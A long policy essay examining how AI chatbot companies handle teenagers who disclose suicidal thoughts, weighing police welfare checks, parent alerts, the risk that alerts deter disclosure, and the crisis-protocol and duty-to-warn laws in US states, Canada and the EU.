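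None of this applies straightforwardly to suicide. A person who threatens others endangers people who don't know about the threat and can't protect themselves, and investigating her is ordinary police work. When a child threatens only herself, the company violates the privacy of the person it is trying to protect, and a police visit may itself hurt her. Someone closer to her can often help instead. The 200 referrals concern possible violence, so they don't show how OpenAI treats a suicidal teenager. The attacker's own death is a reminder that some conversations involve both risks. A reviewer who reports a threat to others should always tell the police if the person may also be suicidal.

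### Whether a visit helps

The best argument for sending emergency responders is that an interrupted suicide attempt often isn't repeated. Richard Seiden (1978) followed up 515 people who had been physically stopped from killing themselves in San Francisco. Many years later, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. These people were in the middle of an attempt, so the finding supports a fast response to a child who has begun to act much more than it supports a visit to a child with vague suicidal thoughts. No published study seems to have measured whether welfare checks requested by a technology company save lives.

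Most welfare checks end peacefully, but some end in serious injury or death. The Washington Post found that, over three years, US police shot and killed 178 people they had been called to help. In 2020 a Salt Lake City officer shot and seriously wounded Linden Cameron, a 13-year-old autistic boy, after his mother asked for help with a mental health crisis. Laniyonu and Goff (2021) estimated that people with serious mental illness experience police force at more than 11 times the rate of other people. Some of that gap may come from how often they meet the police, and the study doesn't measure the risk of a single visit. Still, a company that asks for armed officers should be able to explain why an ambulance or a crisis team wouldn't be enough.

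The evidence on mobile crisis teams for young people is encouraging. Fendrich, Ives, Kurz and colleagues (2019) compared young people in Connecticut who had seen such a team with similar young people who had gone to an emergency department. The first group had about 25% lower odds of a later emergency visit for mental health. Families weren't randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

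A gentler response is also justified at a lower probability of crisis. Under the earlier rule, where a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, the threshold for a police visit was 33%. If a crisis team does half as much harm as the police when there is no crisis and just as much good when there is one, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. A company that can reach crisis teams could therefore help some children whose risk is too uncertain to justify calling the police.

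A visit may also end with the child being hospitalized, sometimes against their will. The strongest evidence about borderline cases comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where people brought in for evaluation see whichever doctor is on duty, and some doctors commit many more patients than others. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) used this near-random assignment to study patients whom some doctors would have hospitalized and others would have sent home. Hospitalization more than doubled these patients' chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months, and nearly doubled their chance of facing a violent crime charge.

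That is an alarming result, and the method makes it more credible than a simple comparison, in which hospital patients do worse partly because they were already more ill. But it applies only to patients whom some doctors would hospitalize and others wouldn't, so it doesn't suggest sending home a child who has just attempted suicide. The researchers found signs that hospitalization disrupted people's earnings and housing. That would matter less to a 15-year-old who lives with her parents, although she could fall behind at school or lose touch with friends.

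A study of nearly 200,000 US veterans with suicidal thoughts or recent attempts also suggests that hospital care helps some people and harms others. Ross, Bossarte and colleagues (2024) estimated that it lowered the risk of a later attempt for 28% of them and raised it for 24%. Veterans are mostly adult men, so the percentages can't be applied to teenagers. There is less research on young people, but Jones, Gius, Shields and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 whom hospitals had held involuntarily. Most said the experience had damaged their trust, and some stopped telling anyone about suicidal feelings as a result.

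When a chatbot company contacts emergency services about a child, it leaves later decisions, including whether the child goes into hospital, to police officers and doctors, who may each choose the more restrictive option out of caution. If Maya has written that she will die tonight, won't say where she is and has stopped replying, and her mother's phone goes to voicemail, the reviewer should call emergency services despite those risks. If she is still typing, has no plan for tonight and is willing to talk to a counsellor, the reviewer should connect her to one and keep ringing her mother, without involving the police.

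## Keeping young people willing to disclose

A teenager whose chat led to a police visit may be more careful about what she types next time, and so may her friends. Parent alerts could have the same effect. Detectors and reviewers see only what the child types, so they cannot identify a child in crisis who has become too afraid to write about it.

The argument that alerts backfire starts from teenagers' wish to keep some things from their parents. If they learn that a chatbot company may pass on what they write, some of them will keep their suicidal thoughts to themselves or take them to a product that nobody monitors. Their parents then get no alert, and the teenagers miss the crisis referral they would have received if the company sent no alerts.

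There is good evidence that teenagers care who finds out what they disclose. It is much less certain how many would stop disclosing because of alerts, and the case for alerts depends heavily on that number.

### What teenagers want to keep from their parents

*Confidentiality in health care*, a 1993 survey of 1,295 high school students, found that 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and 25% said they would sometimes go without care if their parents might find out.

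Suicidal thoughts seem to be one of these concerns. Fox, Bettis and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*, surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 who had harmed themselves or thought about suicide and had received mental health treatment. The most common reason they gave for not being honest with a therapist or doctor was fear that a parent would be told. Fox and colleagues recruited them through Instagram advertisements and didn't ask for parental consent. Asking for it would have excluded many of the teenagers with the most to hide. But 95% of those who gave their sex at birth were female, so the survey provides little evidence about boys.

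Privacy is only one of young people's worries about involving their parents. *Parental consent* describes 196 teenagers who refused to let researchers contact their parents about an online programme for eating disorders, or weren't sure about it. Of the 166 who explained why, a third mentioned privacy, 23% said their parents didn't understand mental health or the teenager's problem, and 20% feared how their parents would react.

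An alert may also reveal that a child has been secretly confiding in a chatbot. Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 18% of American parents would be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Maya's mother would learn about the chatbot at the same time as she learned that Maya is suicidal, and she might spend the first ten minutes of their conversation talking about the chatbot.

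Some evidence points the other way. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compared what teenagers and parents wrote on Reddit about AI companions, found that privacy and data harvesting was the risk both groups discussed least. Teenagers who did raise it mentioned companies training on their disclosures, chat logs becoming public and the lack of a therapist's confidentiality. But a girl who is comfortable with a company storing her chats may still object strongly to her father hearing about them.

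Teenagers don't seem to object to being asked about suicide. Danzo, Abler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 young people aged 12 to 18 with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour for *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*. Nearly all of them were comfortable with a doctor asking about it or thought it was important. But they were afraid of how their parents would react and of losing their independence, and some disliked filling in the questionnaire in a waiting room with a parent sitting next to them.

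### What they know about alerts

Alerting parents can deter young people from disclosing only if they know it might happen. A teenager with a linked account agreed to the link, but perhaps a year ago and with schoolwork in mind, so she may not remember that alerts are possible. According to *A Matter of Trust*, even young people who see a doctor often don't know which topics the doctor may take to their parents, though they have some idea that confidentiality has limits. One study found that most had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider. Chatbot users probably know less, especially since ChatGPT told a tester with a linked account that it wouldn't contact her parents.

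A teenager who doesn't know about alerts will keep disclosing until the first one goes out, and then she'll feel tricked. She will probably tell her friends, too. The teenagers Fox and colleagues surveyed had confided in friends about self-harm and suicide more often than in parents, therapists or doctors.

### How many would fall silent

The best experiment, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), randomly assigned 562 students at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to talk about sexuality, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The share willing to go back to that doctor was 72%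 after the complete promise, 62% after the promise with exceptions and 53% after no promise.

Admitting to exceptions therefore did ten percentage points worse than promising total secrecy. But a company that alerts parents can't honestly promise total secrecy. It can either explain the exceptions or keep quiet about them, and in this trial explaining them did nine points better. With fewer than 200 students in each group, that gap could be due to chance. The students were also judging a stranger on a tape, and none had to disclose anything.

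The effect was much larger when researchers asked real teenagers about suicide. *Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003) compared answers from 12- to 17-year-olds who took part before and after the study began warning participants that it would report suicidal thoughts. Of those promised confidentiality, 8% reported such thoughts, compared with 1% of those who were warned, according to *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013). If the two groups were otherwise alike, the warning deterred about seven in eight of the teenagers who would have disclosed suicidal thoughts.

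That is probably close to the worst case. The groups weren't randomly assigned, and the warning may have put off some teenagers who would otherwise have ticked the box carelessly. The teenagers also had little to gain by answering. *Adolescent preventive health research at a crossroads* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2001) reports on a project presented to them as a study of alcohol and HIV prevention, so nobody joined it to get help with suicidal thoughts, whereas a girl who opens a chatbot at midnight wants an answer.

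*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) found a smaller effect in 789 members of the US National Guard, who each answered two questionnaires. On the one that stayed with the researchers, 9.4% reported current thoughts of suicide, compared with 6.0% on the one that could lead to a referral to military mental health staff, a fall of 36%. Some of the inconsistency was noise, because fear of a referral can't explain why 39% of the soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts on the referral questionnaire denied them on the more private one. The result may also not carry over to teenagers, who worry about their parents rather than their careers.

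These studies concern people who have been warned, but others have asked young people what they did after someone broke their confidence. In the survey by Fox and colleagues, nearly half of the teenagers said that a therapist had told their parents about self-harm or suicidal thoughts without permission, or had forced them to tell. Those who had experienced only this kind of disclosure were the most likely to hide things from therapists afterwards and the least likely to expect to disclose again. There were only 64 of them, and therapists may be more likely to override teenagers who are already secretive or in greater danger, so these disclosures may not have caused all of the later secrecy.

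This silence can be hard to notice. In Jones and colleagues' study of involuntary hospitalization, some of the young people kept going to appointments but didn't mention their suicidal feelings. A teenager could do the same with a chatbot, using it every day for homework and telling it that she's fine, and the company couldn't tell from its usage figures that anything had changed.

### How far this carries over to chatbots

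Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether parent alerts change what teenagers tell a chatbot. Studies from clinics and surveys agree that teenagers disclose less when their parents might be told. There is no obvious reason why chatbots would reverse this effect, but its size could be quite different.

It might be smaller because of timing. The students in California and the teenagers in the consent study heard about confidentiality just before they had to decide what to say. A chatbot user may have read the notice months earlier and is unlikely to be thinking about a settings page when in distress.

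The effect might be larger with chatbots because they are so easy to leave. A young patient who distrusts her doctor has to find another one, which usually involves a parent. A chatbot user can unlink her account, open a new one with a false age, use the product without logging in or download a different app in a couple of minutes. Another mainstream chatbot will probably still give her a hotline number, but a poorly designed companion app might not, and might encourage her to harm herself. If she tells a friend instead, she could be better off, as long as the friend tells an adult.

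Teenagers who stop using a chatbot because of alerts may be those in the greatest danger. NEJM Clinician summarizes an analysis of interviews with 1,123 boys and 1,315 girls in a national American study. Boys who cited confidentiality as a reason for avoiding health care had higher rates of depression, suicidal ideation and suicide attempts than boys who didn't.

### What an alert has to be worth

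Suppose 1,000 teenagers with linked accounts would tell a chatbot that they are suicidal if no alerts existed. All of them would get a supportive reply with a crisis referral. The company then introduces alerts, and its software and reviewers together catch 80% of disclosures. If nobody changes what they write, the company sends 800 alerts.

Now suppose 30% no longer disclose. Of the 700 who still do, 560 have a parent who gets an alert and 140 get only the reply. The other 300 get neither an alert nor a reply.

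Let *r* be the benefit of the reply and *a* the extra benefit of an alert. Without alerts the total benefit is 1,000 × *r*. With them it is 700 × *r* + 560 × *a*. Alerts do more good than harm if

560 × *a* > 300 × *r*

so an alert has to add at least 0.54 times as much as the reply does. More generally, if a share *s* of teenagers fall silent and the system catches a share *d* of disclosures, an alert must be worth more than *s* ÷ (*d* × (1 − *s*)) replies.

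| Share who fall silent | Alerts sent | Teenagers who receive nothing | Replies an alert must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 720 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 560 | 300 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
| 87.5% | 100 | 875 | 8.75 |

The last row uses the fall in disclosure that Lothen-Kline and colleagues observed. Alerts would be very hard to defend if disclosure fell that much. If it fell by 30%, slightly less than among the soldiers, alerts look worthwhile as long as telling a parent helps even roughly as much as giving the child a hotline number.

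The required value of *a* is an average over all alerts, including those that a parent sees too late or handles badly, so the alerts that help must exceed it. In the earlier coverage example, only about 60% of alerts led a parent to respond in time and in a way that helped. If the rest do neither good nor harm, each helpful alert must do about 0.9 times as much good as a reply. The harm from false alarms, and from alerts that make things worse at home, must also be subtracted from the benefit. If the 300 who fall silent would have gained twice as much from the reply as the others, because they were in more danger, the required value doubles.

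Rumour could do more damage than the alerts. Suppose that only 160 of 1,000 suicidal teenagers can trigger an alert, the same share as in the coverage example. If 30% of those 160 stop disclosing, and 10% of the other 840 also stop because they have heard that "it tells your parents", the company loses 132 disclosures and sends about 90 alerts. To make up for the loss, each alert must now do as much good as about 1.5 replies. Nearly two thirds of the teenagers who stopped disclosing could not have triggered an alert, so it is well worth telling teenagers without a linked account that no parent will get one.

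### Families who learned too late

The reply to the deterrence argument is that a disclosure nobody hears about may not protect anyone. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist hadn't known she was suicidal. Months later, the friend looked through Sophie's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT therapist called Harry. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it isn't clear whether she contacted it.

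Rottenberg was 29, so a parent alert for teenagers would not have covered her. Adam Raine was 16, and his parents also found his conversations only after his death. If alerts deter people from disclosing suicidal thoughts, they would have put at risk the crisis referrals that both received, but those referrals weren't enough. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained human, which these tools don't do.

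Many young people who confide in chatbots do so secretly. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026). About a fifth had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told no one. Jones and Boyd found that parents often don't notice this use on their own.

These deaths can't settle the matter, because nobody knows what Rottenberg would have typed if she had expected her mother to hear about it. She might have written the same things and been found in time, or she might have written nothing. People who stay silent because they fear an alert leave no transcript for a journalist to read, so the public will see the harm from keeping conversations private far more often than the harm from discouraging people from disclosing.

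The disagreement is mainly about how much the conversation itself helps. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 91.7% of those who had asked for advice found it at least somewhat helpful, but that figure covers every kind of worry and doesn't measure whether they were safer. If a chatbot's reply does little for a teenager who is close to acting, *r* is small and even a modest benefit from alerts justifies them. But if the conversation helps her cope until morning, losing it is serious. The conversation seems likely to do little for a child with a plan, but more likely to help one with a vague wish not to be here. That favours alerting parents about the most dangerous disclosures and keeping the others private, with a crisis referral.

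### The failure of Samaritans Radar

In October 2014 Samaritans, the British suicide prevention charity, launched Radar, a free app that scanned Twitter. Anyone could sign up to be emailed when a person they followed posted a phrase such as "hate myself" or "tired of being alone". It was meant to help friends notice a cry for help that they might otherwise have scrolled past. Within days a few thousand people had signed up, and the app was monitoring more than a million accounts.

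The owners of those accounts hadn't agreed to be monitored, and the app didn't tell them when it sent an email about them. Some of the angriest critics were people who used Twitter to talk about their own mental health. They pointed out that a stalker or bully could sign up and learn when a victim was most vulnerable, and some said they would stop posting about how they felt. Samaritans replied that the tweets were already public. It offered to exclude people who asked, which meant someone in distress had to contact the charity to stop the app from alerting strangers about her. Samaritans suspended the app nine days after launch and later closed it permanently.

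Radar shows that a trusted charity with good intentions can very quickly lose the confidence of the people it wants to help. The app closed before anyone could measure how many of them stopped posting.

Chatbot companies have avoided Radar's worst mistakes, mainly through linked accounts and human review. But chats feel private, unlike public tweets, so a teenager has more to lose when a company passes them on. Much like Radar, OpenAI and Meta also don't let the teenager choose who is alerted, since they limit alerts to a parent or guardian.

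### Clear notice in advance

Radar was far more likely to surprise the people it monitored than the people who used it. A company can prevent such surprise by showing both the teenager and the parent a short explanation when their accounts are linked. Several groups have asked for something similar. Teenagers aged 14 to 18 in Britain wanted mental health chatbots to be clear about their privacy arrangements and their limits, according to *Current Landscape and Future Directions for Mental Health Conversational Agents for Youth*. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which drew on Australians aged 18 to 30, called for transparent onboarding.

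A notice such as "We may share information where necessary to protect your safety" is accurate but too vague to be useful, because it could cover anything from a bad mood to an overdose. A better notice might read: "If you write something that makes us think your life could be in danger, a trained person may read that chat and tell your mum. She won't see what you wrote. We won't contact her because you're sad, angry or arguing with her." The last sentence probably matters most, since it shows the teenager what she can write without her mum being contacted. The company would have to keep that promise and list any other cases in which it would tell someone, such as calling an ambulance or reporting abuse.

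It is harder to decide when to repeat the notice. The practitioners interviewed by Cha and colleagues thought that chatbots should keep disclosing their limitations during a conversation, and there is a similar case for repeating the limits of privacy. But a reminder at the first sign of distress would give the teenager the same kind of warning that participants read in Lothen-Kline and colleagues' study, just as she was deciding whether to speak. A reminder right after she discloses would feel like a trap. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the notice every few months at a calm moment and have the chatbot answer truthfully whenever she asks who can find out. Some teenagers will say no more once they hear the answer, but if the chatbot deceived them, they would not confide in it again after finding out.

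A company could find out fairly cheaply how much its notice deters people. It could show teenagers one of two honest versions at random and count how many in each group later disclose suicidal thoughts. If 0.15% normally do so in a week, a one-week experiment would need about 100,000 teenagers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 30% difference. Few academics could recruit that many, but it would be an ordinary experiment for OpenAI or Meta.

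### Telling the teenager first

One hopeful result from the survey by Fox and colleagues is that the 155 teenagers whose therapists had told their parents only with the teenager's permission, or had helped the teenager tell them, mostly reported no effect on their relationships with their parents or their therapists. Many said it made them more open in therapy and more willing to go. A parent finding out may therefore damage trust less than the teenager having no say in it, although these teenagers may also have had kinder parents to begin with.

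A chatbot company could copy this when the danger isn't immediate. Suppose Maya writes on Tuesday that she has thought about killing herself but has no plan. A reviewer decides her mother should know. The chatbot explains this to Maya and gives her until Wednesday evening to tell her mother first. It can help her write the first sentence, or let her choose between two versions of the alert. If she hasn't confirmed by then that she told her mother, the company sends the alert. If she says she has, the company still sends a brief message asking her mother to check in, because Maya might only say so to make the chatbot stop.

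The delay has to be shorter when the risk is higher. If Maya says at any point that she has picked a day, a reviewer should look again at once, and if the day is today, her mother should be told before Maya is. The chatbot should also let Maya choose how her mother finds out, but not whether she does. Asking "may we tell your mum?" and then ignoring a refusal would do more harm than never asking.

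### Letting them choose the adult

Adults who use ChatGPT can already choose who receives an alert about them, and teenagers could have a similar option. When Maya and her mother link their accounts, they could agree that an alert goes first to Maya's aunt, and then to her mother if the aunt doesn't respond within an hour. This wouldn't suit a child whose home is dangerous, but most families could make the choice together.

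Letting teenagers choose which adult receives alerts might also persuade more of them to take part. In the earlier coverage example, alerts helped 122 of 1,500 teenagers in crisis, mainly because only 20% of those the company recognized as minors had a linked account. If offering this choice raised that share to 30%, alerts would help 183.

Contacting an aunt first has drawbacks. She may live two hours away, and she can't consent to medical treatment or lock the medicine cabinet in someone else's house. She might promise Maya to keep quiet. Many parents would also be hurt to come second, or furious if something went wrong while the aunt was deciding what to do. For imminent risk, the company should contact both adults at the same time and tell Maya this when she makes the choice.

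### Narrow triggers

Parents and professionals broadly agree on what should not trigger an alert. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), interviewees thought parents should be notified of explicit self-harm or suicidal ideation, but not of ordinary sadness or loneliness. Some suggested steps in between, with a hotline number for a fleeting mention and an alert for repeated disclosures or a pattern. Experts worried that constant oversight would destroy the openness that makes a companion useful. Parents were less willing to wait, and one said "100% contact me" about any suicidal message.

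A narrower trigger misses some crises, but it can make up for that if more teenagers keep talking. Suppose that, in the example with 1,000 teenagers, the company alerts parents only about plans, intent or recent self-harm. The share of disclosures that lead to an alert falls from 80% to 60%, but teenagers feel safer, so only 10% fall silent instead of 30%. The company sends 540 alerts instead of 560, but the alerts concern more serious cases and 200 more teenagers get a crisis referral. If the narrower trigger didn't change what teenagers wrote, the company would send 140 fewer alerts, and the only benefit would be fewer false alarms. The decision therefore depends on whether teenagers notice the change and believe it.

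Meta alerts a parent even when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, which makes it harder to keep teenagers willing to disclose because they can't predict which remarks will trigger an alert. Its other supervision tools may discourage disclosure as much. ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026) praises the company for alerting parents only to serious risks and not showing them the conversation, but notes that supervising parents can see the general topics their teenager discussed with Meta AI over the previous seven days. A teenager who expects a parent to check that list may avoid sensitive topics altogether, even if Meta rarely sends alerts.

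## Meeting the legal duties to detect, report and protect privacy

OpenAI and Meta started alerting parents voluntarily. Legislators have since begun to require some of what the companies were doing, but older privacy laws still limit what a company may read and whom it may tell.

Companies face four kinds of rules. Some require a crisis protocol, a set procedure for detecting suicidal users and directing them to help. Others require the company to notify a parent or an authority, and others to publish figures about what it does. Privacy laws limit how it reads and shares a child's conversations. Nearly all the new chatbot laws require a protocol, but very few require the company to notify anyone outside the chat.

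### Crisis protocols in New York and California

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, as Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (State of New York, 2025), defines an AI companion as a product that remembers earlier conversations, asks emotional questions that the user didn't prompt, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A companion app is clearly covered, but the maker of a general chatbot could argue that its product is exempt, even if thousands of teenagers confide in it.

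An operator of an AI companion must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation, or about $5.5 million a year. A penalty of that size could force a small app to close but would have little effect on OpenAI.

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) exempts a bot only if people use it solely for customer service, productivity and similar tasks, so ChatGPT would be less likely to qualify for an exemption than in New York. The operator must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing self-harm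 content and to refer users of any age to crisis services when they express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

Neither law requires a human reviewer or a parent alert. Maya's chatbot could have met the referral duty in both states by giving her a hotline number on the night she named a day. Had the laws been in force, ChatGPT might also have met that duty with Adam Raine, if OpenAI is right that the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times.

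By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, all of which require detection and a crisis referral. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, report that the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

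The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law calls for "additional intervention", based on clinical best practice, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. This requirement concerns what the AI does next, so a better reply inside the chat may be enough, without escalation to anyone outside it.

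More state laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, and NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write rules that exempt key products. No federal law seems to require a crisis protocol. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

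### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Its crisis rule is stricter than those in New York and California. If a user expresses suicidal ideation, or an intention to self-harm or to seriously hurt someone else, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the interaction and direct the user to help. Under section 51, reproduced in Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34*, the help must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user talk to a human.

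A company that reads the word "interrupt" in section 51 cautiously might cut a child off as soon as she mentions death. The clinicians who advised Meta warned against ending these conversations abruptly. A safer reading is that the chatbot must stop what it was doing, such as helping with homework or role-playing, and keep talking with her until she reaches a person. The regulator could say so in its guidelines.

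The bill would let cabinet decide by regulation which chatbots it covers. The definition is broad and includes any public chatbot that people could use to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, as Barry Sookman's *Canada’s Bill C-34* (2026) explains. The proposed Digital Safety Commission could fine an operator C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Courts could impose up to C$20 million or 5% for the worst offences. An operator that took all reasonable care would have a defence, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

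The Safe Social Media Act is not law yet. In early December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the committee that the bill leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to a commission that doesn't exist yet. DLA Piper expects that it could take years for every provision to come into force.

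### Duties to tell a parent or the police

California has gone further than the other states. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which legislators named after Adam Raine. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and could face legal liability if they fail to act. The law also limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires safety plans. OpenAI supported it. California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January unless their text sets another date.

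A company's duty to alert parents depends on what counts as detecting a threat. If a court decided that any automated flag is enough, the company in the example with one million teenagers would have to alert the parents of all 11,335 teenagers flagged each week, including 9,985 flagged in error, and delaying alerts for human review would be illegal. If detection instead requires a reviewer to confirm the flag, false alerts fall to about 1,000 a week. A company should define detection in its safety plan before a court has to rule on it.

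A legal duty that applies only once a company detects a crisis also gives the company an incentive to detect fewer. If it raises its detection threshold, it has to alert fewer parents, and nobody outside the company can see the crises it missed. New York partly addresses this by requiring reasonable efforts to detect crises, and a law on parent alerts needs a similar requirement.

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly inform the police or a court. Suicide isn't a crime, so Maya's messages wouldn't trigger the duty, but a child's account of a violent father could. The article covers services that store information for their users, and it is still debatable whether a chatbot is one. Britain's Online Safety Act and Australia's online safety codes mainly concern harmful material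 that reaches children, and neither seems to require a company to tell anyone that a child is in crisis.

| Law | Who it covers | Trigger | Duty | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | AI companions with all three listed features | A user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | Detect it and make a crisis referral | Up to $15,000 a day | In force |
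| California, SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | The same | Crisis referral and yearly figures | Lawsuits for $1,000 per violation, or actual losses if greater | In force; figures due from July 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Chatbot operators | The chatbot detects a threat of self-harm | Alert the parents | Possible liability for failing to act | Signed in September 2026 |
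| Canada, Bill C-34 | Chatbots that regulations will specify | Suicidal ideation, or intent to self-harm or seriously hurt others | Interrupt, connect to a human service, and publish a safety plan | Up to C$10 million or 3% of revenue; more for the worst offences | In committee |
| EU, Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Inform the authorities | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | In force; unclear for chatbots |

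Bill C-34 wouldn't require a company to call the police. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says the commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about threats to others. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that the bill doesn't define a crisis service, so the term could include the police. The requirement that the service let the user talk to someone suggests a helpline. Adding a sentence that excludes the police except in an emergency would make this clear.

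### Duties to publish figures

From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year, along with their protocols. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online.

These figures will show very little about how well a company detects crises. If a chatbot made a referral for every flag, the total wouldn't show how many referrals were unnecessary or how many crises the detector had missed. A company with a worse detector might report more referrals. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier draft would have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal ideation and to undergo regular independent audits. The audits would have been much more useful than either count, but the enacted text includes neither requirement.

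Bill C-34 would make each company publish a digital safety plan describing its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how many times it did so. A company could therefore comply by stating that it has no criteria. The requirement responds to the argument over OpenAI's silence before the Tumbler Ridge attack. It covers only threats to other people, so companies would not have to disclose when they send responders to a suicidal child. Parliament could fix this by adding threats to the user's own life and requiring companies to report the number of parent alerts.

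Chatbot users would also get a named person to contact and a tool to report that the operator had failed to respond to someone in crisis. Freezenet questions who would use the tool, since only the user sees the conversation. A parent who finds the chats afterwards might use it, or a teenager whose chatbot ignored her when she said she was suicidal and helped with her essay instead.

### Whether a therapist's duty to warn applies

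In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many other states have adopted a version of this duty.

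The *Tarasoff* duty is hard to apply to a chatbot that hears from a suicidal child, for two reasons. It arises from the special relationship between therapist and patient, which a software company normally doesn't have with its users. It also protects people other than the patient. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), parents whose daughter had died by suicide argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them. A California appeal court refused to extend *Tarasoff* that far, reasoning that confidentiality should give way to prevent violence to others, but not to warn of a patient's danger to herself. If a psychiatrist had no duty to tell the parents, a court won't readily use *Tarasoff* to impose one on OpenAI.

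A chatbot company could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. The pastors weren't therapists, and the court worried that liability would discourage people from offering informal help.

The best precedent for parents is a Maryland school case, *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991). Friends of a 13-year-old girl had told school counsellors that she intended to kill herself. When the counsellors asked her, she denied it, and they didn't tell her father. After her death, the state's highest court held that they had a duty to use reasonable means to try to prevent the suicide, and pointed out how easily they could have phoned him. The girl's denial is similar to Maya's "fine". But a school, unlike a chatbot company, takes charge of children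 during the day, and not all courts in other states have followed Maryland.

The traditional duty to warn is a weak basis for suing a chatbot company over a user's suicide. It is a stronger basis when a user threatens an identifiable person, although the company could still argue that it isn't the user's therapist. A company that advertises its chatbot as a therapist, or employs human therapists, is in a much weaker position to argue this.

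### Whether detecting more creates more liability

Families have mostly argued instead that the chatbot is a defective product, which means they don't have to prove a special relationship. Adam Raine's parents argue this, citing the 377 flags as evidence that OpenAI could have stepped in. British Columbia's lawsuit includes a related argument about OpenAI's decision not to call the police.

An earlier case against Character.AI, over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer in Florida, tested part of this theory. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of his mother's claims proceed, including product liability claims over the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a chatbot company is liable for failing to escalate a flag.

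In their defense, companies can dispute that an alert would have prevented the death, point to the user's attempts to get around safeguards, or invoke Section 230 or free speech. Causation may be the hardest point for families to prove, because they have to show what a parent would have done if warned.

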